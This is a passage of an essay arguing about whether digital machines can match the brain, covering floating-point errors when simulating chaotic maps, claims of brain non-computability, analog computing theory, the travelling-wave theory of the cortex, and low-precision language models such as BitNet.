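The reason is clear in binary, where 0.6875 (½ + ⅛ + 1/16) is written 0.1011. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. The sequence is therefore 0.1011, 0.011, 0.11, 0.1, 0, which reaches zero in four steps because the number started with four digits after the point.

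Most numbers have binary digits that never end. One third is 0.010101… in binary, so the sequence that starts there alternates between ⅓ and ⅔ forever. Nearly all the numbers between 0 and 1 are irrational, which means their digits also never fall into a repeating pattern. From almost every starting value, the sequence ranges over the whole interval without settling, spends equal time in stretches of equal length, and averages ½.

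A computer can't store such a number. The usual format, *floating point*, keeps a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Every starting value in a computer is therefore like 0.6875, but with more digits. *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) explains that the 23 stored digits of a single-precision number are gone after 23 steps, and that the 52 of a double-precision number take longer. Very small numbers last longer because their leading zeros have to go first. *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026) reports a test of every single-precision number between 0 and 1, in which the last one reached zero after 149 doublings. The computer's long-run average is therefore 0 instead of the correct ½.

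The computer rounds the starting value once, and every doubling and subtraction after that is exact. Specialists knew about this case long before 2019. In *When Chaos Meets Computers*, Li (2004) analysed it along with a similar map and cautioned that the results don't carry over directly to most other chaotic systems.

### Other multipliers and more digits

Boghosian and his colleagues studied other multipliers. There are only about a billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, so they could trace all of them. Because there are finitely many numbers, any sequence must eventually repeat a value, and from then on it cycles. They found every cycle, calculated how likely a random start was to end up in each, and weighted the average by those probabilities. The result is what an infinitely long simulation with infinitely many starting values would give, so the remaining error can't come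 from too short a run.

With any even multiplier, the computed values end at zero. Odd whole-number multipliers give nearly correct results, though the errors are still about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would explain. Errors with fractional multipliers are harder to notice because the results look plausible. The computed averages of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰⁰ differed from the exact ones by up to about 2.5 per cent for a multiplier of 5/4, 7.5 per cent for 3/2 and 14 per cent for 4/3. For 3/2, the true map has infinitely many cycles, but the computer's version has only ten, the longest of which is 11,050 steps.

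Boghosian and colleagues argued that using longer numbers would not fix these problems. They are clearly right about doubling, since extra digits only delay the failure. The problem is not specific to binary, because a computer that counted in base three would fail in the same way when multiplying by multiples of three. In Tufts Now (2019), Boghosian added that even a quantum computer would have the problem if it used floating-point numbers.

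For fractions, though, they had calculated the cycles only in single precision and inferred that cycles would stay too short and too few at any precision. Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* and got a different answer. For multipliers from 1 up to but not including 2, more precise numbers always brought the computed values closer to the true distribution, and in double precision the match was good. The errors persisted only for 2 and the other even numbers. Peter Coveney co-wrote both papers. Three years after the second, Highfield still tells readers that more digits can't erase the problem, which is true of doubling but misleading about the more typical multipliers he has just mentioned.

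Adding a digit of precision doesn't always reduce the error, however. Ah-Weng and Coveney measured error by how far, on average, one would have to move the computed values to make their distribution match the true one. For another chaotic rule, the logistic map (xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)), the long-run error was 0.097 in single precision and 0.016 with one digit fewer. They also found that a longer run can be less accurate than a short one. Rounding makes separate sequences merge, and after 100 steps fewer than a million of the original billion values were still reachable. The single-precision average was most accurate after 95 steps, when its error was about two hundred times smaller than in the long run. They recommend averaging many short runs instead of relying on a long one.

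The usual defence of such simulations is the *shadowing lemma*, which states that, for a certain class of chaotic systems, every computed sequence stays close to some true sequence. Boghosian and colleagues reply that this true sequence may be atypical. For example, a computed run of the doubling map that ends at zero is a true sequence of the map, but almost no true starting value produces one like it. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) raises the same doubt using 8-bit numbers. Only 49 of these lie between 0 and 1, so a single diagram can show every path and every cycle.

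These examples all have one variable, whereas a brain has billions, and the number of variables greatly affects how soon a simulation repeats. Klöwer's team simulated a simplified model of the atmosphere with crude 16-bit numbers and looked for cycles as they added variables. The longest cycle they found was 6,756 steps with four variables, 294,995 with five, and about 33 billion with nine. If the trend continued, a model with a million variables would not repeat for roughly 10^100,000 steps. That is a bold extrapolation from a few small cases, and Klöwer and colleagues warn that more complicated systems might behave differently. But even if the growth were far slower, the cycles would still be too long for a simulation to complete. Adding variables also improved the statistics more than adding digits did.

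### Replacing the lost digit

Even the doubling map can be kept going on a digital computer with a simple change. If the computer keeps *n* binary digits after the point, each doubling deletes the first digit and leaves an empty place at the end, which ordinary arithmetic fills with a zero. A coin toss can fill it instead, with a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails. If the first four tosses give 1, 0, 0 and 1, then 0.1011 becomes 0.0111, 0.1110, 0.1100 and 0.1001. In decimals the sequence is 0.6875, 0.4375, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5625, and it can continue indefinitely without getting stuck at zero.

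After *n* steps, none of the original digits remain. Each digit is then an independent coin toss, so all 2ⁿ storable values are equally likely and their average is ½ − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. With 23 digits, this average differs from the correct one by less than one part in eight million.

The coin tosses do more than correct the average. The starting digits, followed by all the coin tosses in order, form one endless binary number. If the true doubling map starts from that number, the computer's value at each step is the first *n* digits of the map's value. The computed sequence therefore stays within 1/2ⁿ of a true one forever. Because the digits are random, that true sequence is almost certain to be typical, which the shadowing lemma doesn't guarantee.

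Random digits have to be added in the right place, though. *Stochastic rounding*, which rounds a result up or down by chance, doesn't help with doubling, because no result needs rounding. On other maps its effects are mixed. When the multiplier is the golden ratio (about 1.618), Ah-Weng and Coveney found that it made the final error about 165 times smaller in single precision but 2.4 times larger with 11 digits, where a chance rounding is much more likely to turn the value into zero, where it stays. In the published experiments, the closest thing to the coin toss is a number format tried by Klöwer and colleagues, which stores logarithms. In that format the subtraction does need rounding, and the rounding can put a 1 in the last place. With only 16 bits, this cut the error for doubling from 0.5 to 0.05.

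A digital machine can simulate the coin with a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary program whose output passes for random in this kind of use. The output eventually repeats, but the generator that Klöwer's team used takes 2¹²⁸ − 1 steps to do so, or about 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

Suppose an analog circuit doubles a voltage and subtracts one volt whenever the result reaches one volt. No real circuit holds a voltage exactly, so suppose also that noise swamps everything after the tenth binary digit. After ten doublings, the circuit has lost every measurable digit of its starting voltage, and its present voltage is amplified noise. It keeps wandering, as the exact mathematical map does, but only because noise keeps supplying new digits. Boghosian and colleagues compared a computer with a mathematical ideal that has infinitely many digits, and the analog circuit doesn't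 match that ideal either. Coveney told the Science Museum that "the behaviour of the real world is richer than any digital computer can capture", but nobody has shown that the real world has the ideal's extra digits.

### Cicurel and Nicolelis

Highfield asks only for doubt, but the mathematician Ronald Cicurel and the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis claimed much more in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). The Nicolelis Lab's website describes the book as a refutation of the idea that any Turing machine could simulate the brain's capacities. A *Turing machine* is an idealised digital computer with unlimited time and memory, so if they are right, no future digital chip could simulate those capacities either.

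Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed the book, summarize the argument in three steps. First, the brain processes information both digitally and by analog means. Second, its analog part consists of the electromagnetic fields that nerve tissue generates. Third, nobody can compute how those fields arise or what they do, so a digital simulation will always leave something out.

The first two steps are claims about biology, and a believer in digital AI could accept them. Von Neumann had already called the nervous system a mixture of digital and analog. Electric currents in the brain certainly produce fields, and how much those fields affect the brain's processing is a question for experiment. The argument therefore depends on the third step. Engineers routinely calculate electromagnetic fields for aerials and electric motors, so for that step to hold, the brain's fields would have to differ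 in some way that makes them impossible to calculate.

Explaining his reasons in a 2015 interview with Kathleen Miles, Nicolelis described non-computable functions as "things that cannot be solved analytically", that is, by a formula. But a number can be computable without having a formula. It is *computable* if some program can produce it to any accuracy one asks for. For example, the equation x = cos x has no solution that can be written as an ordinary formula, but pressing the cosine key repeatedly on a calculator set to radians gives 0.739. Most of the equations that scientists solve by computer have no formula for their solutions. Non-computable problems do exist. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nicolelis would need to show that the brain's fields solve a problem of that kind.

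He also argues that nobody can predict the stock market second by second, or what he will type into a search engine tomorrow. That may well be true, but a program fed with random numbers is unpredictable too. He adds that evolution was a long series of accidents that nobody could replay, and that people can't reverse-engineer a thing they didn't build. The accidents explain how the brain came to be as it is, but they don't stop anyone from measuring the brain as it is now. Biologists work out how hearts and kidneys function without rerunning their evolution.

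Nicolelis also appeals to Kurt Gödel, who he says showed that mathematicians need intuition. Gödel actually proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A human mathematician would escape that limit only if she could reliably recognise all such truths, and nobody has shown that she can. Nicolelis went on to predict that computer-written text would contain no metaphors or irony, which hasn't held up well.

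Campero and colleagues list the demand for some non-computable ability separately from the demand for analog processing, and Cicurel and Nicolelis's argument shows why the two should be kept separate. Cicurel and Nicolelis have evidence that the brain uses analog processing, but they treat it as evidence that the brain does something non-computable. They would need a theorem showing that the first implies the second.

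### What exact real numbers would add

The basic mathematical result counts against the claim that a digital computer can't reproduce a continuous system, although some theorems appear to support that claim. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised analog computer built from units that add, multiply and integrate (accumulate a quantity over time). Olivier Bournez reviews what mathematicians have since proved about it in a chapter of Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. If the inputs lie in a closed, bounded range, Shannon's machine and a Turing machine can compute exactly the same functions, where "compute" means coming as close to the right value as anyone asks, given enough time.

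The exceptions come from giving the analog machine exact real numbers. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that a neural network with loops has the power of a Turing machine if its weights are fractions, and more than that if its weights can be any real numbers. The extra power comes from answers stored in a weight. For example, if all possible programs are numbered, the *n*th binary digit of a weight can be 1 if the *n*th program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. Such a number exists, though no program could produce it. To find out whether program *n* stops, the network only has to read digit *n*. It can do this with the doubling map, by doubling the number *n* − 1 times, dropping the whole part each time, and checking whether the result is at least ½. (Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction spaces the digits out so that a continuous unit can read them.) The network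 is therefore looking up answers that somebody would first have had to put in the weight, and works out nothing that a Turing machine couldn't.

The trick also needs infinitely many correct digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that with noise of quite general kinds, such networks can do no more than a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Maass and Sontag then looked at noise that follows a bell curve, which has some chance, however slight, of pushing a value a long way off. They found that such networks can't even do everything that a finite automaton can, because the noise eventually wipes out any memory, and the output can depend reliably only on recent inputs. Noise therefore removes the extra power and some of the ordinary power too. (A real laptop is only a finite automaton as well, since its memory is limited.)

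A result by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards looks more promising for Cicurel and Nicolelis, since electromagnetic fields travel as waves. In 1981, Pour-El and Richards described a three-dimensional wave whose starting shape a program can compute to any accuracy, although no program can compute its later shape. When a wave converges on one point from all sides, its height there depends on both the height and the steepness of the starting shape. A low ripple can still be steep, so a program may compute all the heights accurately and get the slopes badly wrong. They arranged infinitely many such ripples so that computing the later wave would amount to solving a problem that no program can solve.

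Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that whether a program can compute a later wave from its starting shape depends on how the closeness of two waves is measured. If only heights count, two starting shapes can be arbitrarily close and still lead to very different waves, and the later wave may not be computable. If slopes count too, as they do in a wave's energy, a program can compute the later wave. The second measure seems more natural for physics, because steep ripples take energy to make. Bournez regards both the exact weights and Pour-El and Richards's wave as artefacts of unphysical idealisation. He writes that the extra power disappears as soon as the computation has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* claims that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system whose equations are known. Pour-El and Richards's wave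 is a reason to add "to within any realistic noise", but this qualification gives little support for treating the brain as an exception, because living tissue is warm and noisy.

None of this shows that a digital machine could do the work quickly enough, which matters because the weak form of the necessity premise is about resources. Clock time is a poor way to compare analog and digital machines, because an analog computer can run the same equations a thousand times faster just by using quicker integrators. Bournez instead uses the length of the solution's path. By that measure, a Turing machine can compute a function in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) exactly when an analog machine can compute it along a path of polynomial length. The precision the analog machine must maintain corresponds to the Turing machine's memory,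 so an analog machine that seems to need few resources may need high precision. However, these results allow large constant factors, so an analog brain could still need far fewer resources than a digital simulation of it.

### How much a noisy signal can carry

Shannon also found how much information a noisy signal can carry. If the noise follows a bell curve, then each sample of the signal carries at most

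½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits,

where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. With a ratio of 1,000, this comes to ½ log₂(1,001), or about 5 bits, which is enough to tell about 32 levels apart. Each further bit requires a ratio four times as large. To match the 23 stored digits of a single-precision number, the signal would have to be about 70 trillion times as powerful as the noise, and an exact real number would require no noise at all.

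A continuous signal with a limited range of frequencies can be reconstructed from a finite number of samples a second. If it contains no frequencies above 1,000 cycles a second, 2,000 samples a second are enough, and at 5 bits each they carry at most 10,000 bits a second. Using more bits per sample would only record the noise in finer detail. The brain's signals seem to have similarly low precision. Von Neumann's estimate for pulse rates comes to at most 10 bits, and measurements of synapses suggest a few bits each.

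If the brain is chaotic, it amplifies noise, so digits far below the noise level still affect what it does next, as a defender of Highfield could point out. But those digits carry no information about anything the person has seen or learned. They help determine which of many possible thoughts comes next, and other noise with the same statistics would work as well.

### Copying a brain and matching one

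To predict exactly what a particular brain will do next year, a machine would need to know the brain's present state far more precisely than anyone could measure it, as well as all the noise that will affect it until then. If the brain is chaotic, no digital computer will ever do this. An analog computer won't either, and neither would a second living brain that matched the first as closely as physics allows, because the two would soon behave differently.

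Intelligence can't depend on reproducing a mental process exactly, because people can't do that either. A student who could take the same exam twice, starting from very nearly the same state of mind, would phrase her answers differently and perhaps take the questions in another order, but she would still pass. To match her, a machine would have to give equally good answers, but they wouldn't have to be the same ones. Turing made this point in 1950 with his imitation of the differential analyser, which gets the spread of answers right without predicting any single one.

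The more serious worry, raised by Ah-Weng and Coveney, is that a simulation might get the spread wrong without anyone noticing. Nobody can rule this out in advance for a simulated brain. It is encouraging that weather forecasters already use single precision and that researchers have had good results with even fewer digits in climate models. A brain is also easier to simulate than the Bernoulli map in one respect. Klöwer and colleagues note that many natural systems have no fixed point to get stuck on because something outside keeps driving them, and a brain constantly receives new input from its senses. Anyone who simulated a brain would still have to check the simulation against real brains over the time spans that mattered.

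Engineers don't have to simulate a brain to build an intelligent machine. A language model's arithmetic doesn't have to match a continuous process, so the errors that arise when a digital computer simulates a chaotic system are not evidence about what the model can do.

The map also doesn't settle much about consciousness, which is Highfield's actual subject. If consciousness requires realising the brain's continuous process and not just simulating it, how well computers handle chaos doesn't matter. If a good enough simulation would be conscious, the question is how good it has to be, and a standard that ruled out every machine with finite precision would probably rule out the noisy brain too.

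## The theory that the cortex computes with travelling waves

Cicurel and Nicolelis thought the brain's electromagnetic fields do something no computer could calculate. A more recent theory also gives these fields a role in thinking, but doesn't require them to do anything non-computable. Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy, neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set it out in *Analog Cognition and Consciousness*, a review in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in August 2026. They argue that electrical waves organise thinking in the *cortex*, the brain's folded outer layer, and compute by adding and cancelling where they meet. If they are right, the critics have good scientific support for the analog part of step 1, the claim that human intelligence depends on analog processing.

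### From versatile neurons to waves

A brain wave is a rhythmic rise and fall in the combined electrical activity of many neurons. It travels if neighbouring patches of cortex reach their peaks one after another. Neuroscientists sort waves by frequency, though the boundaries vary a little between papers. Theta waves have about 4 to 10 cycles a second, alpha and beta waves together about 10 to 30, and gamma waves about 40 to 90.

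The theory starts with neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that handles rules and plans. Many of them respond to different things in different tasks, and Miller compares them to baseball's utility players in an interview with Isaacs-Thomas (2026), *How Does the Brain Control Itself?* The brain has to get the right neurons working together at the right moment. Rewiring synapses is too slow for that, because a task can change in a fraction of a second.

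Miller proposes that slower brain waves control faster ones. According to MIT's Picower Institute, where he works, the theory holds that synapses store memories and goals, and the neurons they connect produce the slower alpha and beta waves by firing together. The faster gamma waves accompany the spikes that carry incoming information. Where beta is strong, it suppresses gamma and the spikes, so Miller likens beta waves to a stencil that leaves only some patches of cortex free to work.

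*Working memory control dynamics follow principles of spatial computing* (Lundqvist, Brincat and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to remembering two objects in order. If different patches hold the first and second objects, beta can fall in one patch and stay high in the other, so that the animal recalls only the object it needs. This fits earlier recordings in *Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout* (2018). After the animal responded, beta was high and gamma low only at the sites that had held the remembered objects, and information about the last object dropped sharply at the same time.

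Active neurons create an electric field around them, which slightly shifts the voltage of nearby cells and makes them more or less likely to spike. Neuroscientists call this *ephaptic coupling*. It needs no synapse and acts very fast. MIT News describes a 2023 study from Miller's laboratory in which the field "appeared to drive" the neurons' activity. More direct evidence comes from a series of experiments on brain tissue kept alive in a dish. One laboratory cut through the tissue and found that rhythmic activity could still cross the gap, carried by the tissue's own field. These experiments show that fields can influence neurons, but not how much they contribute when an animal is thinking.

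### Adding two waves

The last step is the analog computation itself. Take two waves of the same frequency and the same height A, and let φ be the phase difference, meaning how far one lags behind the other, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. Where they overlap, they make a single wave of height

2A|cos(φ/2)|.

At a phase difference of 0 degrees, the peaks coincide and the combined height is 2A. At 90 degrees, it is 2A × cos 45°, or about 1.41A. At 180 degrees, each peak meets a trough and the waves cancel. As the phase difference gradually increases from 0 to 180 degrees, the height falls smoothly from 2A to zero.

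If the two waves travel in opposite directions, the phase difference also changes from place to place, so the waves reinforce each other at some points and cancel at points halfway between. Waves that met in the cortex could create active and quiet patches this way, without a central switch.

But a brain can't do much with addition alone. Like an artificial network, it also needs a nonlinearity, and the obvious candidate is the threshold at which a neuron spikes. Miller's theory therefore seems to need both the all-or-nothing and the graded parts of the nervous system, a combination close to von Neumann's mixture.

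### Five predictions

The gating part of the theory has had the most thorough test. Miller, Mikael Lundqvist and Pawel Herman named it *spatial computing* in 2023 because it depends on where on the cortex the waves are strong. In *Oscillatory control of cortical space as a computational dimension* (2025), Chen, Brincat and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of non-human primates, using four arrays of electrodes that picked up both the waves and the spikes of individual neurons. The animals had to remember objects, remember a sequence of objects, or sort what they saw into categories. In a sequence task, an animal might see a blue square and then a green triangle, and later judge whether new shapes matched them in the same order. The shapes are the content, and the instruction to compare them in order is the rule.

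The Picower Institute sets out the five predictions and the results:

1. Alpha and beta waves should carry the rules. Both waves and spikes did, but the waves did so more strongly, with peaks at the times when the animal needed the rules.
2. Spikes should carry what the animal saw. They did, and the alpha and beta waves did not.
3. The waves should form patterns across the cortex. They did, and the patterns changed with the conditions of the task.
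4. Spikes should carry less sensory information where and when the waves are strong. They did.
5. The waves should vary with the animal's performance from trial to trial. They differed between correct and mistaken trials, and the differences had to do with mistakes about the rules, such as the order of the shapes, and not with which shapes they were.

The waves also grew stronger as the researchers made the categories more abstract and the sorting harder.

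All five results are correlations. The fourth would appear even if waves had no effect, provided that neurons in a resting patch tend to fall into a slow shared rhythm and lose it when the patch becomes active. The fifth is harder to dismiss, because the waves reflected the particular kind of mistake an animal made. But the spikes that led the animal to apply the wrong rule may also have produced the matching wave.

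The five predictions all concern gating, which a digital program can do by multiplying a signal by a number between 0 and 1. Artificial networks have learned to use such gates since the 1990s. None of the predictions concerns waves adding or cancelling, so even if further tests fully confirm spatial computing, they will show that the cortex controls its activity with waves but leave open whether it also uses them to do arithmetic.

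Miller's best evidence for the arithmetic comes from rotating waves. Neuroscientists often describe the activity of many neurons as a single point in an abstract space, which moves as the activity changes. In research that Technology Networks reported in 2025, the point moved in a circle after a distraction, and a wave rotated across the cortex at the same speed. Miller said that the two didn't have to match, and took the match as a sign of analog computation. The match seems less surprising if we start with the wave. If it keeps circling past the same neurons, they will become active in the same order each time, and the point that represents their activity will trace a loop.

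To show that the cortex computes by adding waves, researchers would have to find two waves that represent two quantities, then show that the combined wave represents their sum and that other neurons use it. Miller told the Picower Institute that his group plans to look for signs of analog computation in the waves, and stressed that the idea is still a theory.

### Theta waves and waves of vision

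Another study from Miller's laboratory, published in *Cell Reports* in November 2026, examined theta waves, a slower rhythm. The Picower Institute's *Timely, far-reaching theta waves help organize cognition, study shows* describes a game in which animals remembered patterns of dots and sorted them into two categories. Matthew Broschard and his colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in two prefrontal areas and in the frontal eye fields, which help direct the gaze. In the frontal eye fields, the spikes carried the most information about the animal's choice while the theta wave was falling and the least while it was rising. When the animal learned whether it had chosen correctly, information about the outcome also became linked to the wave's phase. Han, Brincat and colleagues (2026) had already found that theta phase in the same area predicted how well animals performed a memory task.

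Broschard's team also used a method called Granger causality to estimate the direction of theta influence between areas. At the moment of choice, it ran from the prefrontal areas to the frontal eye fields, and after a mistake it ran the other way, according to Neuroscience News' *Low-Frequency Theta Waves Organize Frontal Cortex Cognition* (2026). Granger causality tests whether adding the past of one signal improves predictions of another signal based on its own past. The method can't establish a cause on its own. If a third area sent the same signal to two areas and it reached one slightly earlier, that area would appear to drive the other.

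Research on vision suggests a different role for the waves. The Salk Institute's *Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (2026) summarises a July review in *Neuron* by Lyle Muller, John Reynolds and two colleagues. The review proposes that waves in the visual cortex adjust perception from moment to moment, turn recent input into an internal representation, predict what will come next, and store and replay patterns of events. Reynolds's laboratory had found in 2020 that travelling waves in awake animals correlated with whether an animal noticed an object in front of it.

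Nothing in Reynolds's account suggests that such a system is beyond a digital machine. He compares it to a large language model because both learn the statistical structure of their input and use it to generate output that fits that structure. He also holds that experience shapes the synapses that generate the waves, so what the animal has learned is stored in the strengths of its connections, as in an artificial network.

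### Engine noise

Not everyone thinks the waves have a function. Quanta Magazine's *Surprisingly Complex Waves Reveal the Brain's Inner Workings* (2026) explains that neuroscientists traditionally compared them to the sound of an engine, which shows that it is running. Scientific American's *"Traveling" Brain Waves May Be Critical for Cognition* (2018) made the same comparison but contrasted it with a study by Joshua Jacobs's team at Columbia University, in which waves in the human cortex became more organised depending on how well people were doing a task.

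More correlations won't show whether the waves contribute to computation, because a by-product also varies with the process that produces it. A mechanic can tell from an engine's sound that one cylinder is misfiring, but muffling the sound doesn't affect how the car runs. The equivalent test in the brain would be to change a wave while leaving everything else about the neurons the same. That is difficult because the waves come from the neurons' own activity, though researchers can influence them from outside the skull.

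The closest work so far is on anaesthetics, by Miller and the anaesthesiologist Emery Brown. They found that three drugs that act on different molecules disrupt the waves in similar ways as they cause unconsciousness. The Picower Institute, in its account of a lecture Miller gave in November 2025, adds that the drugs upset the balance between beta and gamma waves, make it harder for waves to spread between regions, and push waves out of phase with each other.

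Giving someone a drug is a real intervention, and three such different drugs would be unlikely to have the same effect on the waves by coincidence. But each drug also changes the neurons, and if waves are a by-product, anything that stops neurons from working together will change the waves too. The experiments also bear mainly on consciousness. Miller thinks a person is conscious when wave patterns grow large enough to unify the cortex. He may be right, but the reasons an unconscious patient can't pass a test of intelligence tell us little about how a waking person solves an equation.

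Given the experiments on cut tissue, I find it hard to maintain that waves are only a by-product. But waves could have an effect without carrying out the computations on which thinking depends, and most of the evidence is compatible with waves helping to time and direct computations done by spikes and synapses.

### Biological computationalism

In *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue more broadly that brains do compute, but that the computation is inseparable from the living matter that carries it out. They call this position *biological computationalism*. The press release *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2025) names three features of biological computation.

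- It is a hybrid of events and fields. Spikes are discrete events, but they take place within continuous electrical fields, and each affects the other.
- It runs across several scales that have no clean interfaces between them. A programmer can ignore the transistors in a laptop, because the layers of a computer are built to keep their details to themselves. Changes in a brain cell's chemistry can alter the whole network, and the network's activity can alter the chemistry.
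- Limits on energy shape how the brain draws conclusions and learns.

Miller's theory gives an example of the first feature, and Chirimuuta's argument about the brain's economy resembles the third. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that anyone who wants to build a conscious machine should look for the right kind of physical system, not just the right program.

This argument is about consciousness, and a machine whose software can be cleanly separated from its hardware needn't give worse answers. The separation even has advantages for performance, since engineers can copy a trained network exactly and run it on thousands of machines.

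### From brain waves to AI

Miller's own contrast with AI is mostly about energy use. He told Isaacs-Thomas that waves solve an entire equation in parallel, whereas digital computing works one step at a time. He thinks this is why the brain runs on 20 watts, while companies build power plants for their data centres.

Miller's description of digital computing fits the machines of the 1950s better than the chips that run language models, which do thousands of operations at once. The comparison of power use is also uneven, because a data centre serves many people and a brain serves one. Miller could still be right that waves save energy, and he and his co-authors say they would expect evolution to take advantage of them. As with Chirimuuta's argument, that would help explain why brains use waves, but not why a machine with more power to spare would need them.

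Adding waves takes a digital computer little computation. By the sampling rule from the previous section, about 180 samples a second are enough for a signal whose highest frequency is 90 cycles a second, the top of the gamma range. To add two such waves at a million places on the cortex, a computer would need about 180 million additions a second, which any laptop can manage. Most of the computation in imitating a cortex would go into simulating the neurons that produce the waves and respond to them.

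Researchers have also tested whether waves help artificial networks. *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits* (2025) presents a *recurrent* network, meaning one whose connections form loops, so that past inputs can affect what it does next. Each of its units behaves like a weight on a spring and starts to oscillate when it receives an input. The network learned faster than recurrent networks without oscillation, coped better with noise, and matched their performance with fewer adjustable numbers.

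*Transformers and cortical waves* (Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski, 2024) collects similar findings. In one comparison, recurrent networks with local connections, which generate waves, trained almost a hundred times faster on sequences than randomly connected networks, which don't. In another, a wave-generating network learned to predict upcoming input over short periods. When the researchers randomly shuffled its connections, which would be very hard to do in a brain, its predictions failed, and retraining didn't restore them. Recurrent networks trained to predict sequences also tend to develop connections that support waves without anyone planning it, with each unit exciting its near neighbours and inhibiting those further away.

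These results are good evidence that waves can be useful, and they support Miller against the view that waves are only a by-product. They don't support the necessity premise, because the networks benefited from simulated waves. The networks did learn faster, even though a critic might object that a simulated wave isn't a real one. The comparisons also don't show that AI in general needs waves, because they were with other recurrent networks and not with the *transformers* behind today's language models.

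### Ripples and transformers

A transformer processes a whole stretch of text at once. Its core operation, *self-attention*, represents each word by a list of numbers and links two words more strongly the better their lists match. Muller and colleagues illustrate why such links matter with the sentence "The cat crossed the street because it was hot." "It" could be the cat, the street or the weather, but in French the corresponding pronoun, "il", can't be the street, so a translator has to use the context. Older recurrent networks processed one word at a time and had trouble learning links between distant words.

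People also hear one word at a time. Muller and colleagues suggest that the cortex overcomes this by converting a sequence in time into a pattern in space, much as a transformer lays out a sequence side by side. A small flash of light sets off a ripple of activity in the visual cortex. The ripple's centre corresponds to where the flash was, and its radius depends on how long ago the signal arrived. If a ripple moves at 0.2 millimetres per millisecond and has a radius of 4 millimetres, the flash reached the cortex 20 milliseconds ago. Several flashes make overlapping ripples, and the pattern depends on their order, so the activity across the cortex at any moment contains a record of recent flashes and the order they came in.

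Keller, Muller and colleagues (2024) say that researchers have found waves difficult to reconcile with the standard picture of vision, in which signals pass forward through neurons that each respond to a particular part of the scene. *Transformers and cortical waves* argues that the ripples are sparse enough to adjust neurons' response to new input without overwhelming it, because fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a patch spike as a wave goes by. The ripples move at the speed of signals in the nerve fibres that link neighbouring parts of the cortex, so they don't depend on ephaptic fields.

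The parallel with transformers is a conjecture. A wave crosses much of a visual area in tens of milliseconds, whereas GPT-4 could take in about 240 pages of text, and Muller and colleagues list the length of a wave's memory among their open questions. They suggest that loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, might perform the function of self-attention over longer times, but they have no direct evidence. They also make a testable prediction that the graded voltages of neurons contain more information about the recent past than their spikes do. If this is correct, it will be better evidence for analog processing in the brain than any of the findings on gating.

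Even if the cortex does compute with travelling waves, that wouldn't show that human-level intelligence requires them. Transformers keep track of context without anything like a wave. If waves do the same job in the cortex, digital machines already have a substitute for what the waves do. To show that waves are necessary, critics would have to find some other job that waves do for intelligence, and then a cognitive task that machines can't do without it.

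## Language models with coarse weights and on analog chips

Engineers can make the numbers in an artificial network coarser and see what it loses, whereas nobody can remove the travelling waves from a working brain without changing the rest of it. If intelligence depends on fine analog gradation, a network whose weights can take only a few values should lose abilities that extra size and training can't restore, and a network run on analog hardware, where the weights are physical quantities, might gain some. Engineers have tried both, mainly to save energy and memory, but their results are also relevant to the critics' claim.

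### Rounding a weight

*Quantisation* means rounding a network's numbers to a small set of values. Language models have usually stored each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 codes, while four bits allow 16. If those 16 levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.2374 becomes 0.2. The computer stores it as the integer 2 and keeps one step size, 0.1, for many weights.

A weight limited to three levels keeps little more than its sign. One method takes the average size of the weights in a layer, say 0.3, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to −1, 0 or 1. The weight of 0.2374 gives 0.79, which rounds to 1, so its effective value is 0.3. A weight of 0.7 also ends up as 0.3, because 1 is the highest level, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0. Multiplying an input by −1, 0 or 1 only requires subtracting it, skipping it or adding it.

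A weight with three equally common possible values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Weights in real networks can carry less because the values aren't always equally common. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the values in 29 three-valued language models. In the model with the most zeros, 51.5 per cent of the weights were zero, and they could store it in 1.485 bits per weight.

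### Networks trained with coarse weights

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known three-valued model, developed mostly at Microsoft. The model has 2 billion weights and 8-bit signals between its units, and was trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It averaged 54.2 across 16 tests, against 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of five full-precision models of similar size. It was slightly better than Qwen at school mathematics (58.4 to 56.8) and clearly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53.2 to 60.3). It needed less than a sixth of the memory Qwen did.

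Qwen had fewer weights and more than four times as much training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, compared three-valued models with ordinary ones of the same size. At 3 billion weights, the three-valued model performed slightly better.

A model's performance depends on when its weights are rounded. Ma and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 whose 8 billion weights other developers had rounded to three values after its original training. It averaged 49.8 on eleven tests, while their own model, a quarter of the size, averaged 60.7. A network that learns with coarse weights can adjust them to work within that limit.

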